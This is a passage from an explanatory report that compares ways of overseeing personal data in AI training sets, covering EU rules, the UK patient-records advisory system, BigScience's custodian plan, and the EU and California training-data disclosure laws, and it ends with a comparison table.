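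National governments opposed the AI article in a draft of April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the joint position they agreed on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), supports the idea. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, says the text would let organisations develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. It adds that companies often rely on this basis already, although its legality has been disputed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments kept the existing definition of personal data.

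In *AI*, the campaign group noyb calls the position "digital expropriation". *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) also presents it as a loss for data protection. Since the position's text refers to the existing legal basis of legitimate interest, curators would presumably still have to weigh their interests against those of the people in the data. But a company's critics could no longer argue that training falls outside that basis altogether.

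None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides must negotiate. In early October, the Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

### Patient records without consent

Like dataset curators, British medical researchers have long faced the problem of getting consent from very large numbers of people. A study of cancer survival might need the records of half a million patients, many of whom have moved or died. In England and Wales, researchers can apply to use confidential records without consent, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on whether to approve the application. The group includes doctors, researchers, data specialists and members of the public.

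Applicants must have a medical purpose that is in the public interest. They must explain why they can't ask for consent and why anonymous data would not be enough. The group also expects them to find out what patients think of the plan, publicise it, and let people object. Research projects also need separate approval from an ethics committee. The Health Research Authority, a public body, makes the final decision on research, and the health secretary decides on other uses.

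Approval can come with conditions, and the decision-maker reviews it every year. The group also asks how the applicants will eventually stop needing special permission, by getting consent or removing identifying details. For CommonPool, that could have meant a deadline for blurring the faces and deleting the originals.

Patients in England can also use the national data opt-out, which started in 2018. A patient who registers once is normally left out whenever a hospital or other body releases confidential records with this kind of permission, and doesn't need to know which projects exist. In 2021, more than a million people opted out in a single month after the government announced plans to collect records from family doctors. So people use a simple, well-publicised opt-out when they are worried, and losing so many records at once can be a serious problem for researchers.

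The NHS opt-out works because every patient has an NHS number, much as BigCode's tool relies on account names. The NHS opt-out does not normally apply once an organisation has anonymised the data, so patients who object to any use of their records in AI cannot rely on it.

The group publishes its advice and a list of approved projects, which IRBs don't have to do. This makes its reasoning easier to check, but doesn't show how well it protects patients. The system also depends on the organisation that holds the records to seek permission. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The trust treated this as part of patients' direct care and did not seek permission through the group. In 2017 the data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, partly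 because patients would not have expected their records to be used this way.

The most useful part of the British system for datasets is its close scrutiny of researchers' claims that they can't ask for consent. An IRB has to consider the same question before it waives consent, but the British group specialises in it and expects applicants to consult people like those in the records. The group's authority would be hard to copy for the web, because a hospital can withhold its files until applicants have permission, but a curator can download a public photograph without it.

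### Leaving the data with their custodians

BigScience, the collaboration of about a thousand researchers that built the language model BLOOM in 2022, tried to give holders of web data and other text some of the control that a hospital has over its data. Hugging Face coordinated the collaboration, and Yacine Jernite and colleagues designed its data governance plan.

Under the plan, a newspaper, library or archive would remain the custodian of its collection. It could store the collection itself or entrust it to a host in its region. Developers would sign agreements about how they could use the data, and they would work with the data through the host. A central organisation would coordinate the agreements and help the parties follow common rules. People who objected to something in the data would know whom to contact.

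Each custodian would decide on its own material, and no single committee would approve the whole dataset. A custodian could end a developer's access, which would preserve some control after approval. A board loses that control when curators publish a dataset. Access committees for genetic data also keep some control, but they usually send copies to approved researchers. A library in Vietnam is also more likely than an American board to notice that a collection would embarrass local families.

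BigScience couldn't build this network in time to train BLOOM, so it applied parts of the plan to an ordinary central collection. The team sought permission from some providers, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*. It kept the sources separate until late in the process so that it could treat each one differently, and it released them under different conditions. But about 38 percent of the text came from a collection based on Common Crawl, without any agreement with the website owners. The team used software to look for and remove personal details in that part.

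The results show that a large project can negotiate with some of its sources, but the full plan has not been tested. The plan would also be much harder to apply to CommonPool, whose pictures come from a vast number of websites. *Le Monde* can agree to the use of its articles, but the people it writes about have not agreed to that use. A custodian also has its own interests, and if it needed money, it might sell access on terms that the people in its data would dislike.

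### Disclosure instead of approval

All these procedures require somebody to judge a project. Lawmakers in the EU and California have also tried requiring companies to tell the public what data they trained on, without making them get anyone's permission to use it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, even if they release the model for free. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and give the approximate amount of each type of data. If they scraped the web, they must name their crawlers, say when they used them, and list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template also covers data from users, synthetic data, and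 what the developer did to respect copyright and remove illegal content.

The woman in the graduation photograph might learn from this summary that a developer had used CommonPool or scraped a large photo site, but not whether her picture was included, because the summary doesn't list individual pages or images. If her picture was on a small company's website, that domain would probably not be listed either. An obscure patient forum would probably be left out too, though listing it might matter more than listing a large newspaper. The summary also doesn't have to include an estimate of how many people appear in the data.

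This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could start imposing fines in August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022 to post a high-level description of their training data on their websites. The description must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the types and approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Unlike the European template, the law explicitly requires developers to say whether the datasets include personal information. But they need not say how much personal information the datasets include or what harm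 might result.

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI had sued to block it a few days earlier, arguing that the law would force the company to reveal trade secrets. The law contains no penalties, so enforcement relies on other legislation, such as California's rules on unfair business practices.

The best argument for disclosure is that it gives nobody the power to censor a dataset. Disclosure also costs less than review and covers companies that keep their data secret. If Google had used JFT-300M to train a model covered by these laws, it would have had to disclose some information about the dataset. Website owners who learn that a company has scraped them can block its crawlers or sue, and journalists can ask better questions.

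But a description is a poor substitute for access to the data. Hong and colleagues discovered CommonPool's missed faces by examining the images, and neither form of disclosure would have revealed them. Both laws also allow companies to wait to disclose until they release the model, when it is too late for people who object to stay out of the training. Lawmakers could require the list of domains before training starts, which would give people some chance to object. They could also let approved auditors inspect a sample of the data in confidence to check that the description is accurate.

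### How they compare with an IRB

European regulators come closest to having IRB-like power over companies that scrape the web, but they usually act only after a complaint or when a company consults them. The table describes BigScience's network as planned, since nobody has built all of it.

| Procedure | Timing | Independence | Companies covered | Attention to groups | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
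| IRB | Before research starts, then during it | Often the institution's own board, with at least one outside member | Mainly those with federal money, a commitment to the rule, or medical products to test | Little, because of the long-range effects clause | Can refuse, suspend or end research |
| Ethics and Society Review | Before the grant is paid | Professors at the same university | None that fund themselves | A main purpose | Can advise against funding; the funder decides |
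| NeurIPS ethics review | After data collection, often after release | Reviewers outside the project | Those that submit papers | Yes, including discrimination | The conference can reject a paper but not remove a dataset |
| GDPR assessments | Before work with personal data starts | The organisation assesses itself, with a regulator behind it | Yes | Some, mainly through risks to individuals' rights | The regulator can ban the work or order deletion |
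| UK Confidentiality Advisory Group | Before records are released, then yearly | Independent advice to a public decision-maker | Those that need confidential patient records | Through consultation with patients | The decision-maker can refuse or withdraw permission |
| BigScience's plan | Before access, then throughout | Each custodian decides, with its own interests | Those that sign an agreement | Depends on the custodian and regional host | A custodian can end access to its own data |
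| EU training summary | By the time a model is on the market | The company writes it; the Commission can check | Yes | None required | Fines, and the Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal |
| California's AB 2013 | By the time a system is released | The company writes it | Yes | None required | None in the law itself |
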